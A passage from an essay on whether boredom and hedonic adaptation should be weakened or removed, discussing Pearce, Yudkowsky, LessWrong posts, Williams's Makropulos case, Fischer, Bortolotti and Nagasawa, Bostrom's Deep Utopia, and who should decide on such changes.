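Removing only adaptation to good things would keep this protection, but the result could be odd. Suppose the encyclopedia salesman's reference level can fall but never rise. He is used to selling three a day, and one day he sells none. He feels −3, and his reference level falls halfway, to 1.5. The next day he sells three again and feels +1.5, as he will every day from then on. Two of these days offset the bad one, so an optimizer maximizing his happiness would arrange for him to have a bad day.

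He would also learn less from his feelings. If they can't go above +5, and his reference level is 1.5, he would feel the same whether he sold seven encyclopedias or twelve. This doesn't matter if he has all he needs, but if the extra sales would pay for an operation, his feelings wouldn't help him work out that selling twelve is better.

People might not want complete protection from bad feelings either. A mother whose child has died might refuse a pill that would end her grief within a week, because her child would still be dead and she thinks grief is the right response to that. She might gladly take a pill that let her sleep. Her refusal to end her grief would be hard to explain if grief were only a bad feeling, with no value as a way of recognising what she has lost.

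### Raising the baseline

David Pearce, a philosopher who has campaigned since the 1990s to abolish suffering through biotechnology, wants to shift the whole range of feeling upward. *The Abolitionist Project*, published on his website HedWeb, argues that better living conditions can't raise people's happiness above a partly inherited ceiling. The evidence on work and partners shows that conditions matter a good deal, but it doesn't rule out such a ceiling.

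In *Can science abolish the biology of suffering* (2013), Pearce argues that constant euphoria is incompatible with critical insight and social responsibility. Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically engineering humans for enlightenment?* (2014) quotes his alternative proposal to keep the hedonic treadmill but raise the set point far above its present level. Adding 10 to the salesman's feelings would turn his +8 on Wednesday into +18 and his −1 on Friday into +9. He would enjoy both days but still prefer Wednesday, so he would have the same reason to sell more.

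Under this plan, a dull afternoon would still feel worse than an interesting one. Pearce therefore treats boredom as useful for detecting dull activities but more painful than it needs to be. The plan makes the same change that leaves the simulated program's moves as they were.

Pearce's evidence that it could work in people comes from those who are naturally cheerful and energetic, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. On Pairagraph, he quotes a colleague, Anders Sandberg, who describes his own hedonic set-point as "ridiculously high". Such people show that high spirits and hard work can go together, but raising an ordinary person's mood might not have the same result, since hyperthymic people may differ from others in many other ways.

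People may also need bad feelings in a way that a simple program does not. Pain interrupts whatever a person is doing. A child whose burning hand only felt less pleasant than usual might not pull it away in time. Boredom is rarely that urgent, so softening it is probably safer than softening pain.

Someone who enjoys everything might never look for anything better. HedWeb's *Objections* replies that boosting the brain's dopamine system would make people more motivated and widen the range of activities they find rewarding, so they would be less likely to get stuck. Pearce points out that drugs that block one kind of dopamine receptor tend to reduce novelty-seeking. He also mentions a gene that researchers had linked to a love of novelty, though later studies mostly failed to confirm the link. But stronger motivation could just as well make people more eager to pursue what they already like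 as to look for something new.

### Staying ahead of the treadmill

Yudkowsky would start by changing people's surroundings. *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement* summarises his January 2009 essay on whether life could improve fast enough that people never got used to it. He was reluctant to remove adaptation to good things because this seemed close to tampering with boredom, and because comparison with lesser pleasures might be part of what makes a pleasure good.

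One of his readers doubted that boredom and adaptation were so close, because someone who gets a new book every day can get used to new books without ever being bored.

How much life would have to improve for people to keep feeling good depends on how they judge improvement. In the reference-level model, improvements of the same size are enough. If the salesman sells one more encyclopedia each day than the day before, his feeling settles at +2. If people instead notice only proportional changes, life would have to improve by a constant percentage. At 2% a year, it would be about five times better after 80 years.

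Over much longer lives, that requirement becomes impossible to meet. Yudkowsky supposes that the value of a life can grow as the cube of the size of a person's brain. For that value to grow 2% a year, the brain would need ten times as many atoms every 350 years. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, so it would need all the atoms in the observable universe after roughly 19,000 years. Yudkowsky's figure is about 28,000 years because he counts growth from a single atom.

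For an ordinary lifetime, expectations are a more serious problem. Rayo and Becker's draft discusses a tax policy that makes people's incomes rise as they get older. The policy could make people happier in the long run if their standards depend only on past income, but the benefit disappears if they see each rise coming and include it in their standards. The sister might therefore do better to surprise her brother with a few more outings each month than to promise them in advance.

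Steady improvement could be good for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, some might claim that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being. On that view, whether people feel each improvement matters less.

Yudkowsky does not defend every kind of adaptation. If a genetic set point pulled people back to the same happiness however much their lives improved, he would delete it without hesitation. A feeling that never responds to how people's lives are going can't help them improve those lives. So he, too, values adaptation and boredom partly because they help people detect problems, but he would rather reduce the problems than dull people's response to them.

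### Deleting boredom

*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests that people could edit out boredom, or control when they feel it, in a far future where more progress would hardly improve anyone's life. It accepts that boredom has been useful until now, for example in driving scientific progress. The post compares controlling boredom to how people already avoid company that makes them angry.

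The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anger leads someone to change their situation by leaving bad company, whereas editing out boredom changes only the feeling. That would be harmless if nothing better were available, as the post assumes, but people would have to be sure of this before they gave up boredom, since boredom prompts them to check.

Commenters raised other objections. People might like having friends who are different from themselves, whereas the post imagines a society of identical, perfect individuals. They might also value discovery for its own sake. The poster replied that people could edit these preferences too. But that reply could justify almost any future, since people could be edited not to miss whatever it lacked.

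One reader doubted that people would ever run out of interesting things to do. For example, no finite set of axioms settles every question in mathematics, so mathematicians can always look for new axioms. At least for people who like mathematics, boredom would then always be useful.

*Against Against Boredom* replies with a simple model. An agent estimates how many different futures it could still reach, and what it feels depends on how that number changes:

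feeling = change in number of reachable futures + *c*

Suppose *c* is −2. If a woman learns to drive and gains five new options, she feels +3. If nothing changes, she feels −2, which is boredom. Changing *c* to +2 would make her content to stay at home but would give her no new options. The post concludes that removing boredom improves people's feelings but not their well-being.

This conclusion assumes that a person's well-being is the number of options she has. A hedonist would say that the woman's feelings are her well-being, so the change has made her four points better off. The model also doesn't explain how boredom helps her. Learning to drive feels five points better than staying at home whatever the value of *c*, so someone who always picked the better-feeling option would make the same choices with or without boredom. A negative *c* would change her choices only if she compared her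 feelings with some fixed level, as Dubey and colleagues' programs do when they assign an untried square a value of zero.

The post also compares boredom to a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a dead end. *Utopic Nightmares* answers that future people would understand their feelings well enough to recognise a dead end without boredom. Another reader objected that the only way to find out whether somewhere better exists is to go far enough to look, and that the best place to be may change over time. This objection is strong if people stop exploring altogether, but weaker if machines or other people can explore for them.

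### A hedonist's answer

A hedonist can accept all this and still want to remove boredom once it is no longer useful. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects their experience. Suppose two people feel equally blissful for a thousand years, one because she keeps making discoveries and the other because he can't get bored. To a hedonist, he has lost nothing by missing the discoveries. Pearce adds that a perfectly happy moment could be richer than anything people can now imagine, and he considers monotony an idea from the "Darwinian era".

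Hedonists still have a reason to be careful about removing boredom. A person who can't get bored might stay with a mild pleasure and miss a much greater one, and a hedonist would count all of that missed pleasure as lost welfare. A hedonist would therefore keep the capacity for boredom, or replace it with something equally good at prompting people to look for greater pleasures, until there were few left to find.

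Carlsmith rejects the argument, made by some hedonists, that their view is better justified than its rivals because people know directly from experience that pleasure is good. If the goodness of pleasure is something beyond the feeling itself, having the feeling doesn't reveal it. This objection doesn't show that hedonism is false, but it means that valuing discovery for its own sake is not obviously less justified than valuing only pleasure.

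### Would an endless life be boring?

Philosophers have debated boredom most closely in connection with living forever. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whom an elixir has kept alive for more than 300 years. She has become indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take more of the elixir and dies.

Williams thought this was no accident of her personality. He argued that people are kept going by what he called categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see their children grow up. If a person's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone like her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why she should care now about that very different person's life.

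He also considered removing the immortal woman's boredom. In his view, this would only make her less aware of her circumstances, not improve them. He compared boredom to perception because it lets people notice that their surroundings have little to offer. His position is the clearest case of treating boredom as a detector, but it leaves open whether such surroundings are bad for someone who no longer minds them.

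John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that people can enjoy many pleasures again and again. A person may climb a mountain once to prove that she can and never want to do it again. But good meals, music, sex and prayer can stay rewarding if they are suitably spaced and mixed.

The research on satiation supports Fischer over short periods, since the women who had macaroni cheese once a week did not tire of it. If someone heard ten songs a day and her enjoyment of each took a year to recover, 3,650 songs would last her forever, but only if she recovered completely each time. If every hearing permanently reduced her enjoyment of a song by 1%, then after a hundred hearings she would enjoy it only 37% as much as at first, and after a thousand hardly at all. No experiment has run long enough to detect such a small permanent loss. Forgetting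 might also restore the enjoyment that repetition takes away.

In *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa argued that Williams had misunderstood how boredom works. They drew on psychological research to distinguish situational boredom, a response to something particular such as a repetitive task, from habitual boredom, which affects a person's whole life. A change of activity can relieve situational boredom. Habitual boredom doesn't come from having done everything, since people can suffer from it at twenty.

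This matches the evidence that people prone to boredom often fail to take up the activities open to them. It shows that repetition alone doesn't establish Williams's claim that endless life would be tedious. But psychologists have studied only people who live less than about a century, so their findings can't rule out boredom that would take 300 years to develop.

### Feeling bored and leading a boring life

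The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the opposite possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most writers have imagined "shallow" utopias, in which people still have problems but handle them better. Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if technology had solved their problems.

He separates feeling bored from leading a life that is objectively boring. Sufficiently advanced technology could switch off the feeling, so he thinks no one in such a future would need to be bored unless they wanted to be. But their lives might still be objectively boring. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is never bored, but many people would call his life boring and wouldn't want it for their children.

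It is hard to say what makes a life objectively boring. If interest lies in making important discoveries, the most interesting part of anyone's life may be infancy, when a baby learns that objects still exist when out of sight and that other people have minds. Bostrom points out that adults have already lost this kind of novelty, and few feel their lives are ruined. What counts as boring also depends on who is judging. A mind the size of a planet might find all of human history repetitive, but that wouldn't make any human life worse.

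Someone can therefore accept that a life without boredom might be objectively boring and still doubt that this matters much. The grass counter's life seems to lack friendship, skill and any use to other people. If he had all of those and still spent his mornings counting grass, it would be much harder to say what was wrong with his life.

### Who may decide

The proposals change different people and leave them with different abilities:

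| Proposal | Can people still notice a poor situation? | Does it still feel bad? | Who changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the baseline | Yes, by contrast | No, only less good | Mostly future children, if the method is genetic |
| Keep improving conditions | Yes | Yes, but it happens less often | Nobody |
| Remove boredom | Only by reasoning, or with help | No | Whoever has the treatment |
| Give people a switch | While boredom is on | While boredom is on | Whoever chooses to use it |

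An adult who wanted to stop feeling bored could reasonably decide for herself, as people do when they take medicine for anxiety. Her approval afterwards would be poor evidence that she had decided well, because someone who can't get bored has little reason to want boredom back. Similarly, people's contentment with poor options is weak evidence that those options are good for them. Her preferences before the change should therefore count most, and she should know what she would lose.

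People's present preferences may also be biased. Pearce asks in Farsight whether anyone would urge an alien civilisation that had abolished suffering to bring it back. If not, people may reject his plan to abolish suffering only because they are attached to what they are used to. But his aliens can still tell better from worse. If the aliens instead could not get bored and had played the same game for ten thousand years, many people would hesitate to call that a success, though they might also hesitate to change the aliens against their will.

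Future children have no preferences to consult yet, so their parents would have to decide for them. A higher baseline of happiness would probably leave a child free to choose many kinds of life. Removing boredom might limit that freedom, since a child who was content with the first thing she tried might never discover what else she could do. A reversible treatment that she could choose as an adult would avoid this problem.

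Other people may have their own reasons for wanting to remove boredom and adaptation. An employer would benefit from staff who never tired of a monotonous job, and a government might prefer citizens who never wanted anything new. Even if the workers were happy afterwards, their employer would have lost one of its few reasons to improve the job.

Someone who had turned boredom off might never feel a reason to turn it on again, even though a switch seems to offer the most freedom. She could set a date for it to come back, so that she would be able to feel bored when she decided whether to continue without it. Similarly, if a doctor recommended the sedative for the brother, his sister could ask for regular breaks in the treatment, where medically safe, and find out on those days whether he wanted to go back on it.
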